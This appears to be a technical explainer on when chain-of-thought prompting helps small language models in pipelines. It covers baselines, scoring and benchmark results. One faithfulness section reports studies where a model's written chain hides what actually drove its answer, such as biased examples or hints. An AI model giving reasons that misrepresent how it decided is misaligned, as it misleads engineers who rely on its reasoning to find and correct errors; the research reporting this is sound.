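A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a stage that answers directly has to do all its work while it processes the prompt. A chain of thought gives the model many more rounds of calculation, each of which can use the text written so far.

Suppose the online shop refunds any parcel that is more than ten days late. To decide whether order 48213 qualifies without writing anything down first, the model has to both count the days between 3 and 17 November and compare the total with ten. If it first writes "The parcel is 14 days late", the number 14 becomes part of its input, and it only has to compare 14 with ten.

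The chain therefore gives the model both extra calculation and a place to keep intermediate results. Extra calculation alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated Wei and colleagues' test of replacing the written steps with dots, this time using rows as long as the longest chain sampled for each question. The dots didn't make the 175-billion-parameter model more accurate on any of eight multiple-choice tasks.

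### When reasoning breaks even

The effect of a chain on the answer can be written as a formula:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z p(*z* | *x*) p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the input, *z* is a chain and *y* is the final answer. The term p(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *z*, and p(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that it answers *y* after writing *z*. The sum covers every chain the model could write. A single run samples only one of them, so the formula describes the average over many runs.

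Suppose a stage is right 80% of the time when it answers directly. After a sound chain it is right 95% of the time, and after an unsound one 20%. If *s* is the share of chains that are sound, then

accuracy with reasoning = 0.95*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) = 0.20 + 0.75*s*

This is above 0.80 only if *s* is above 0.80. Reasoning pays only if more than 80% of the chains are sound:

| Sound chains | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain over direct answers (points) |
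|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | +15 |
| 90% | 87.5% | +7.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 72.5% | −7.5 |
| 50% | 57.5% | −22.5 |

Reasoning in steps can make a weak model less accurate because small errors add up over a chain. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, 81% of its four-step chains are sound, but only 77% of its five-step chains are. If its accuracy without reasoning is between those two figures, the fifth step turns a small gain into a loss. A stronger model that gets each step right 99% of the time still writes sound five-step chains 95% of the time.

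The break-even point also depends on how accurate the direct answers are. If the stage were right only 30% of the time without reasoning, reasoning would help as long as more than about 13% of its chains were sound. Reasoning can therefore help a small model with arithmetic it can hardly do directly, yet hurt the same model on a classification task it already does well.

There is evidence that errors in a chain of thought greatly reduce smaller models' accuracy. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports tests in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% in models under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% in larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1. *Stands to Reason* (2025) describes a similar problem on the narrow task of detecting idioms. Small models trained to reason often began by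 defining the expression wrongly, which made the final label almost random.

A flawed chain doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 chains from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and classed the reasoning as flawed in 50% to 69% of the correct outputs, depending on the model. That share also depends on how strict the scoring is. But if flawed chains often end in the right answer, the 20% figure is too pessimistic for some tasks. At 60%, reasoning would break even when 57% of chains are sound.

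Adding "think step by step" also changes the prompt, *x*, so comparing answers with and without the instruction measures the effects of the instruction and the written steps together. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) separates the two and suggests that some of the gain may come from the instruction.

### A chain as a series of smaller choices

The break-even example doesn't explain why a sound chain should make the answer easier to get right. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer an explanation that treats every answer as a choice among *N* possible answers, or classes. In their account, the error of a direct answer follows a power law, which means that it grows with *N* raised to a fixed exponent:

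E_direct = *c* *N*^(2/*d*) *D*^(−1/*d*)

*D* is the number of training examples, *c* is a constant, and *d* is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Error grows with the number of classes for two reasons. The training examples are spread over more classes, so a new input tends to lie farther from the nearest example of its own class. The classes are also packed more closely, so the model has to switch between answers over a shorter distance. Each effect contributes a factor of *N*^(1/*d*).

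A chain replaces this one large choice with several small ones. If it has *n* steps with *m* options each, it can reach *N* = *m*ⁿ answers. The total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step:

E_chain ≤ *c* *D*^(−1/*d*) × *n* *m*^(2/*d*)

Nadgir and colleagues use *d* = 3 for illustration. With that value, and leaving out the factor that both formulas share, the direct error for a task with 1,000 possible answers is 1,000^(2/3) = 100. Three steps with ten options each give 3 × 10^(2/3), or about 14, so the chain is far better. For a task with four possible answers, the direct error is about 2.5 and two steps with two options each give about 3.2, so the chain is worse.

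The theory also covers chains that are longer than the task needs, for instance because the model keeps checking its work. Nadgir and colleagues call this "thinking". It has a threshold at *m** = e^(*d*/2) options per step, which is about 4.5 when *d* = 3. If the necessary steps have fewer options than this, making the chain longer raises the error. If they have more, extra steps help until the chain reaches an optimal depth of

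*n** = (2/*d*) ln *N*

and the error starts to rise again after that. With *d* = 3, the optimal depth is 4.6 steps for 1,000 answers and 0.9 for four. A stage that chooses among `order_tracking`, `refund`, `complaint` and `other` should therefore do best with one step, which is a direct answer. A larger *d* lowers the optimal depth further.

Nadgir and colleagues confirmed the threshold with small models trained on artificial logic tasks. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, using five prompts that ranged from "Only show important steps" to instructions to check every step twice. On both sets, error was lowest when the reasoning was of intermediate length. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove an optimal length exists. None of the five prompts asked for a direct answer, so the experiment didn't compare reasoning with answering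 directly.

The number of possible labels doesn't by itself determine whether a chain of thought improves accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that a chain raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Boolean Expressions, a task about logical formulas, from 58% to 84%, even though the only possible answers are true and false.

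One likely reason is that the theory assumes similar inputs belong to the same class. Nadgir and colleagues found the power law when they grouped images by meaning, but not when they grouped them at random. Logical formulas are more like the random groups, because adding one "not" can reverse the answer while changing almost nothing else. Tickets about missing parcels mostly resemble one another, so the prediction is more plausible for the category stage than for a stage that applies a refund rule with dates and exceptions, even if the refund stage outputs only yes or no.

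Nadgir and colleagues say that both *m* and *d* are hard to measure on real tasks, so a builder can't simply calculate the right depth. The theory is more useful as a reason to expect little benefit from reasoning when a stage has few labels and similar inputs get the same label.

### Getting the answer from one hidden state

Mehrafarin and Konstas asked whether a model needs to write the whole chain of thought to benefit from it. They tested this by changing a hidden state, the vector a model computes for a token at one of its layers. They used two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks that included arithmetic, logic, dates and humour.

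For each question, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and save the hidden states of the chain.
2. Run it with a prompt that asks for only the answer. Replace the last hidden state of this prompt with one state from the chain, and see whether the model now answers correctly. Repeat this for every saved state. The states that lead to the correct answer are called "recovering" and the others "failed".
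3. Average the recovering states, average the failed states, and subtract half of the failed average from the recovering one. The result is a direction for that question.
4. Run the direct prompt again, and rotate its last hidden state once to point in that direction, without changing its length. Then let the model generate as usual.

These are the average results over the 25 tasks:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
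|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, rotated in the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, rotated towards the failed average | 9% | 16% |
| Direct prompt, rotated in the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

With each question's own direction, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens, compared with 197 and 245 for their chains of thought. They still wrote short calculations when a problem needed them. Llama wrote 39 tokens per problem on GSM8K but 3 on Boolean Expressions.

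The result shows that a model may be able to solve a problem even when its direct answer is wrong. One change to its internal state before it writes anything can be enough to lead it to the right answer. The result also shows that most of the text in a typical chain isn't strictly necessary.

The 85% figure is better read as what the model can reach with help than as evidence that it already had the answer but didn't output it. The labels in the second step come from comparing each output with the correct answer, so the direction contains information about that answer. On a true-or-false question, the rotation might do little more than push the model towards "true". This is less of a concern for arithmetic, where a random push is unlikely to produce the right number, but some of the saved states come from late in the chain and may already contain the result.

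For the same reason, the method can't run in a pipeline. It needs the question's chain, a separate test of each saved state, and the correct answer, which is what the pipeline stage is supposed to produce. A single direction that worked for a whole task would avoid this problem, but averaging the directions brought Llama's accuracy back to 46%. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from its direct prompt, and accuracy again stayed at the level of direct answers. They suggest training models on the directions they collected as future work.

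### Whether the answer depends on the chain

Builders often read chains to find out why a stage went wrong. This works only if the chain is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. The formula above allows for unfaithful chains because p(*y* | *x*, *z*) depends on the input as well as the chain, so the model can write a chain and then answer from the prompt alone. *CASE* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the instruction to the answer.

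In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models rely on their written chains of thought. They either cut a chain short and asked for the answer, or put a mistake into one sentence and had the model write the rest again. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on that part of the chain. Reliance varied greatly between tasks. Having the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and one similar benchmark, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

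On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model needed a chain less because it could more often get the answer without one. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning on these tasks, though all of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Another 2023 study, by Turpin and colleagues, tested whether chains mention what influenced the model's answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same failure with a misleading hint, where the answer changes to match the hint but the chain barely changes. Researchers disagree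 about how much to conclude from an unmentioned hint, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning one.

### The last line problem

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identifies a flaw in the way researchers test which steps matter. The study gave models finished chains for GSM8K problems, with errors in the first, middle or last third. For Qwen 2.5-3B, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points, while errors elsewhere had almost no effect. This difference does not establish that the model did its important reasoning at the end.

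But the chains ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and the errors had changed that line too. When Garcia removed the line and kept all the reasoning, errors in the last third lowered the score by only 4 points, so most of the effect in the original test came from changing the stated answer.

This is a serious problem for studies that edit finished chains. It affects the mistake test by Lanham and colleagues less, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including any final statement of the answer. Their truncation test is more vulnerable to the problem, since cutting off the end of a chain also removes that statement.

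Garcia then gave models chains with correct steps and a wrong last line. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from the last line 63% of the time, and Mistral-7B did so 98% of the time. Qwen 2.5-7B did so 59% of the time on one test set and 100% on another. Larger models made this error less often, at 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. When Qwen 2.5-3B read chains it had generated itself, with the last line changed, it followed the wrong line 69% of the time.

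The steps still help the model while it is writing them. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own chains and asked for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain. It worked towards its answer step by step, but when it read a finished chain it mostly copied the last line. If a pipeline passes a whole chain to another small model, that model will probably do the same.

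### Hard tasks and easy tasks

A model that is partway through a chain is in a different position, because it can still correct an error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took chains that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, in per cent:

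| Task set | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed a bad step more often on tasks that were harder for them. The type of error mattered much less than the task. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma went wrong 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, was much less likely to follow a bad step.

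The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high because the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. On a random sample of Gemma's outputs, two human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The 24% is still higher than the annotators' figures of 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the overall pattern holds.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found that Llama 3.1 8B solved only 9% of GSM8K problems directly but 85% with a chain. The model clearly needed to write something, so Jia and Mu go too far in calling chains on easy tasks "decorative". It rarely followed a bad step on GSM8K, but that may be because it could work out the correct value again in the steps that followed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests another reason a model might ignore a bad step. A model that was confident of an answer from the start may do better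 to return to that answer than to follow flawed reasoning.

### Reading chains to find faults

Suppose the category stage wrongly labels the ticket about order 48213 as `refund`, and its chain contains the sentence "The customer is asking for their money back." An engineer will probably blame that sentence and add a line about conditional requests to the prompt. That may be the right fix, but the prompt could also have led the model to `refund` first, with the sentence generated to match. If most of the worked examples in the prompt end in `refund`, they may have caused the error, and the engineer is unlikely to find any mention of them in the chain.

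The engineer can test the explanation by correcting the sentence, deleting the text after it and letting the model continue from there. Continuing the same response is better than pasting the corrected chain into a new request, because in a new request the model may work out the answer again from the ticket. If the label changes to `order_tracking` in most runs, and repeated runs from the original sentence still give `refund`, the sentence affects the label. If the label stays the same, the engineer should change the prompt next, starting with the worked examples.

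Fluency is a poor guide to whether a chain is correct. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger Qwen model on the same medical question. Both wrote fluent, confident explanations of about the same length, but they differed on one anatomical fact that decided the answer. For a support ticket, it is more useful to check the chain's facts, such as the dates, the order number and the customer's request, against the message and the shipping record. Code can do some of these checks on every ticket. The label can still be wrong when the chain passes, so the engineer also needs to check the labels.

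## How the gain from reasoning is measured

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy with direct answers, so it depends on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K problems. When they started each answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, it got 25.9% right. With step-by-step reasoning it got 94.0%, a gain of 68 points. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran the same model on the same problems with its thinking mode off, and it scored 93.1%. However, it wrote an average of 152 tokens per problem, which left plenty of room for working. Using that score as the direct baseline would reduce the gain to about one point.

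### Two kinds of direct answer

Researchers usually get direct answers just by asking the model for them. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 of them did nothing to keep the model from reasoning in its reply. To see how much this matters, they had 29 open models, 13 of them with under 10 billion parameters, answer every question with chain-of-thought prompting and under each of two baselines.

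In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer. The model writes the whole reply itself, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

The forced baseline uses the same prompt, but the software writes the reply up to the point where the answer goes. The model can add at most 16 tokens, so it has no room to reason.

One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. Under the forced baseline, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. Under the requested baseline, the prompt included an instruction not to show any working, but the model wrote 84 tokens explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and then correctly answered 3/2.

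The main benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. The team held back a fourth, HotpotQA, until it had analysed the others, to test its findings on new questions. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The team averaged each model's results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, because small changes in wording can affect accuracy. It used greedy decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead changed the average gains of five models on MATH-500 by less than a point.

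### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it has more than 16 tokens, the forced baseline's limit, and write *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. The average *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, *w* ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

Firmer wording only partly solved the problem. On GSM8K, *w* was 100% with no instruction about working, and still 33% when the prompt said "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

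Not every long answer contains reasoning. A judge model read 2,525 requested answers and looked for steps that the question didn't state, such as a calculation. It found such steps in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Almost none of the short answers contained a step, so *w* is roughly an upper limit on how often a model reasons. A builder can measure *w* by counting tokens, without knowing any correct answers.

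Whether models follow an instruction not to reason also depends on the type of answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to large commercial ones. When the models were told to answer without any reasoning, explicit reasoning still appeared in 62% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems, 5% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 0.1% of responses to yes-or-no questions.

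These sets of questions differ in subject as well as format, so Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same mathematics questions in each format for Qwen3-32B. With its thinking mode off and no other instruction about reasoning, the model gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones. The category stage in the support-ticket pipeline picks from four labels, so its direct answers probably contain less reasoning than answers to GSM8K problems do. Reasoning would be more likely to appear in the direct answers of a stage that has to work out how late a parcel is.

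### How the baseline changes the result

If a model reasons in its baseline, the measured gain shrinks because the baseline already includes part of the benefit. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested on mathematics, with its reasoning mode off on the 398 MATH-500 problems that have numeric answers. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long answers to 79% of the problems. Its gain from chain-of-thought prompting was 2.7 points against the requested baseline and 16.0 points against the forced one.

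Models differ in how often they reason unprompted, so the choice of baseline also affects which models appear to benefit most. Across all pairs of models, switching the baseline changed which one gained more in about one in five, from 18% on BIG-Bench Hard to 21% on MATH-500. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order. Switching between two prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline, but in only four under the forced one.

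Examples that show only answers discourage unprompted reasoning. Putting five of them in the prompt cut the average *w* on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. Under the requested baseline, they also lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points, probably because the models lost helpful reasoning. Under the forced baseline, which had no reasoning to lose, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. A builder who adds examples to fix a stage's output format may therefore turn off its reasoning by accident. The result is also somewhat reassuring about the 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, whose direct prompts contained answer-only examples.

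The forced baseline is also imperfect, because beginning a model's reply can do more than prevent reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely reasoned when asked for an answer alone, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the software began its replies.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

A team that knows only a model's gain over the forced baseline can use *w* to estimate its gain over the requested one. Let *C* be the model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, *F* its forced accuracy and *R* its requested accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as its chain-of-thought answers, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Then

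*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*

and subtracting this from *C* gives

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*)

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max, it is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

The estimate is rougher for Ministral 3 8B, which has 8.9 billion parameters. On MATH-500 it scored 81.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 22.1% under the forced baseline, a gain of 59.4 points. Its *w* was 31%, so the corrected gain is 0.69 × 59.4 = 41.0 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 47.9 points, so the correction was too large, probably because the model's long answers were less accurate than its full chains. In the median model of the 29, long requested answers closed only about half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy on this benchmark.

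The correction is still useful for comparing models. On MATH-500, ranking the 29 models by corrected gain ordered 24 of the 406 pairs differently from the ranking based on the requested baseline, compared with 84 pairs for uncorrected gain. On GSM8K, the figures were 48 with the correction and 83 without it.

The correction didn't help on HotpotQA. The median gain from chain-of-thought prompting there was only 0.7 points over the forced baseline, so small differences between the baselines were enough to change the models' ranking. Answer length was also a poor sign of reasoning because many answers are long names. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step.

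A more basic problem is that multiplying a gain of 0.7 by 1 − *w* can only give a number between 0 and 0.7, yet some models' requested and forced accuracy on HotpotQA differed by many points, in one case by 20. Something other than reasoning must have caused most of that difference, so the correction is unreliable for a stage where reasoning adds only a point or two.

### Strict and content scoring

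The gain also depends on which outputs count as correct. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, which in this study was a box around the final answer. Content scoring also accepts correct answers in the wrong format, such as the text of an option instead of its letter. Three members of the team checked 215 outputs that content scoring had accepted and strict scoring had rejected, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

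These are Ministral 3 8B's results on BIG-Bench Hard under each method, with accuracy in per cent and gains in points:

| Scoring | Forced | Requested | Chain of thought | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.8 | 51.3 | 77.4 | 59.6 | 26.1 |
| Content | 48.5 | 52.4 | 82.3 | 33.8 | 29.9 |

With strict scoring, the gain over the forced baseline is more than twice the gain over the requested baseline. Most of the difference arose because the strict rule rejected some forced answers for their format, such as an option letter in bold. With content scoring, the two gains are only 4 points apart. Unprompted reasoning can't explain the difference under strict scoring, since only 0.2% of the model's requested answers were long.

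Other small models show similar effects. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports that Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% on GSM8K with a strict rule and 75% with a flexible one. A looser rule can also lower the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K in three ways. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. Searching for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave 54.6%, because this rule sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

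The best strict scorer for a pipeline stage is the code that will read the stage's output. Scoring the content as well helps a builder decide what to fix. If reasoning raises the content score but lowers the strict score, the model is getting more answers right, so the builder should work on the format.

### Testing a stage as it will run

A pipeline stage with a tight token limit resembles the forced baseline, because the model has no room to reason. If the limit is loose, the stage resembles the requested baseline, and the model may reason even when told to give only the answer.

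A tight token limit alone can give much lower accuracy than the forced baseline. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a 16-token limit but didn't begin the answers for it, and it got only 1.4% right, compared with 25.9% for the forced baseline with the same number of tokens. Every output hit the limit, most likely because the model had started writing out its working. If a stage needs short answers, the builder should begin the answer for the model where the serving software allows it, or include a few answer-only examples.

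A limit can also make reasoning look harmful. With at most 512 tokens per response, turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 93.1% to 56.9%. Nie and colleagues traced this to chains that ran out of room. Only 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct, compared with 31.8% of the unfinished ones:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The 99.0% figure probably overstates how well the thinking mode performs, because easier problems tend to need shorter chains. Even so, the two modes were about equally accurate with a 2,048-token limit, so the 36-point loss depended on the limit. *Broken Chains* (2026) describes the same problem in DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model. With half the usual token budget, the model scored 53% without explicit reasoning and 17% with a chain that the limit cut short.

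Suppose the online shop tests its refund stage with a limit of 1,024 tokens and finds that adding "think step by step" doesn't improve accuracy. It keeps the direct prompt, then lowers the limit to 16 tokens to save money. If the model had been writing out its reasoning even with the direct prompt, accuracy could fall sharply, and the shop couldn't have predicted this from the original test result.

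The shop should therefore compare the two prompts with the token limit, thinking setting and answer-reading code it plans to use. It should also record how long the direct answers are and how many outputs hit the limit. The comparison doesn't take much data. On mathematics, Ariel and colleagues found that *w* from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with *w* from the full run.

A team that hasn't settled on a limit can split its test questions between the two baselines. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain-of-thought prompting on only a third of its models and used a 100-question test to choose them. They judged each test by how much gain the team would lose if it ended up running its models under the less favourable baseline. On GSM8K, the team lost 1.83 points per chosen model with the split test, compared with 2.78 with the better of the two single-baseline tests. The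 loss was also smaller with the split test on the other three benchmarks.

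## Evidence on narrow tasks: classification, entailment and extraction

Most pipeline stages choose a label, decide whether one text supports another, or copy facts into a record. On tasks like these, chain-of-thought prompting has raised small models' scores by more than 40 points and lowered them by 37. Several of the largest gains and losses probably had more to do with how poorly the models answered without reasoning, or with how answers were scored, than with the reasoning.

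### Arithmetic and logic versus everything else

Sprague and colleagues conducted the broadest review of the evidence up to 2024. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons between them. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 with direct answers.

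*To CoT or not to CoT?* calls a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into a formal system that people already agree on. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, but working out where on a river someone could catch water in an upright cup is not. Many tasks fall in between. In a murder mystery where the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity, the rule is formal, but recognising a motive takes common sense. A refund rule is similar, because code can count the days, but deciding whether the customer wants a refund takes judgement.

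Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. On the other questions, direct answers were about as accurate as answers given after reasoning.

The equals sign indicates that the model is calculating, and has no effect of its own. It is of limited use for deciding in advance which inputs need reasoning, because it may not appear until the model writes its chain. A builder can still run the step-by-step prompt on a sample of tickets and check whether the chains contain any calculation. For questions without mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

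Outside mathematics and logic, the biggest gains from chain-of-thought prompting often came on tasks that still required some logic. In one set of moral questions, for example, the model has to judge two scenarios and pick the option that matches both judgments. A pipeline stage that combines two decisions into one label might benefit similarly.

These averages cover models of many sizes, and an average near zero can hide large gains and losses that cancel out, as more recent tests on small models show.

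### Five labelling tasks

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested several ways of reasoning on five labelling tasks. Models sorted news stories into four topics, sorted questions into six types by the kind of answer needed, judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and looked for irony and sarcasm in tweets. The direct prompt asked for exactly one label. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". Both specified the same answer format and contained no worked examples. Each prompt ran five times at a temperature of 0.9, with a limit of 512 tokens per response.

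Their main measure was macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items that should have the label that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. Suppose 90 of 100 tickets are about tracking and 10 are about refunds, and a stage labels every ticket `order_tracking`. Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-F1 is 47%, the average of 95% for tracking and zero for refunds.

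These are the average macro-F1 scores for the four models the team classed as small, with the direct score first and the chain-of-thought second. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | News topics | Question types | Film reviews | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.75 → 86.73 | 85.35 → 84.02 | 92.84 → 93.31 | 66.68 → 65.93 | 51.67 → 52.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.28 → 77.93 | 67.41 → 61.47 | 91.03 → 91.13 | 40.39 → 60.07 | 28.55 → 47.30 |
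| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.86 → 81.51 | 82.88 → 71.53 | 91.24 → 90.85 | 70.19 → 61.97 | 62.14 → 52.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.28 → 83.92 | 81.82 → 75.96 | 92.94 → 90.62 | 44.02 → 66.07 | 31.97 → 52.99 |

Reasoning improved all four models' results on news topics and worsened them on question types, although both tasks use a handful of factual labels. One of the errors on question types suggests why. The correct label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" is "human", but a model that reasoned chose "description". That choice is sensible, since anyone who asks the question wants a description of Lincoln. It's wrong only because the dataset uses a different convention, which a model can't work out by thinking about the question.

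Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks such as irony and sarcasm. Gemma's macro-F1 on sarcasm rose by almost 19 points with reasoning, but its accuracy only reached about chance level for two labels, going from 28.6%, far below chance, to 50.1%. Gemma probably had a strong bias towards one label when it answered directly, and reasoning reduced the bias.

With reasoning, all four models scored between 47 and 53 on sarcasm, while their direct scores ranged from 29 to 62. The two models with the lowest direct scores gained about 20 points, the one with the highest lost 10, and GPT-4o-mini, which started in the middle, barely changed. The size and direction of the change therefore depended mostly on the models' direct scores. The results for irony were much the same.

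Across the five runs, the standard deviation of macro-F1 was larger with reasoning in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. For Gemma on irony it grew from 0.09 to 0.97 points, and for Llama on question types from 0.84 to 2.46. It shrank in the other six, including Llama on sarcasm, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.32. The standard deviation measures how stable the overall score is, but not how often runs agree on a single input, because two runs can mislabel different tweets and still get the same score.

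The increase in token use with reasoning varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B used an average of 71,938 tokens per run for direct answers and 123,828 with reasoning, or 1.7 times as many. The benchmark's efficiency scores, which divide macro-F1 by tokens, imply an increase of about 20 times for Gemma and Llama. Part of the difference between models may come from how each service counts tokens.

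Guo and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B write longer chains of up to 2,048 tokens. Its average macro-F1 over the five tasks was 65.8 with direct answers, 73.9 with ordinary chains and 78.3 with long ones. Most of the improvement over direct answers came from the irony and sarcasm tasks, where Qwen's direct answers were very poor. On the other three tasks, long chains beat direct answers by an average of 1.8 points, while ordinary chains did slightly worse than direct answers. Guo and colleagues describe the benefit of long chains for small models as limited, citing a rise in accuracy from 80.44% to 80.70%, but they measured that rise against self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer, rather than against direct answers.

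### Contract clauses and court rulings

The quality of the direct answers also affects the results on legal tasks. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of legal questions. In one, an entailment task, the model reads a contract clause and a statement and decides whether the clause supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In another, the model reads part of a court opinion with a citation removed and picks the matching holding, or legal ruling, from five options labelled A to E.

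Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy on the contracts by 8.5 points and lowered it on the holdings by 16.0. These are the scores for each model, in per cent:

| Model | Contracts, direct | Contracts, reasoning | Holdings, direct | Holdings, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.1 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 75.9 | 77.6 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.7 | 79.9 | 34.3 | 53.7 |
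| Mistral-7B | 67.5 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 60.5 | 68.7 | 46.4 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.3 | 43.2 | 57.7 | 37.1 |
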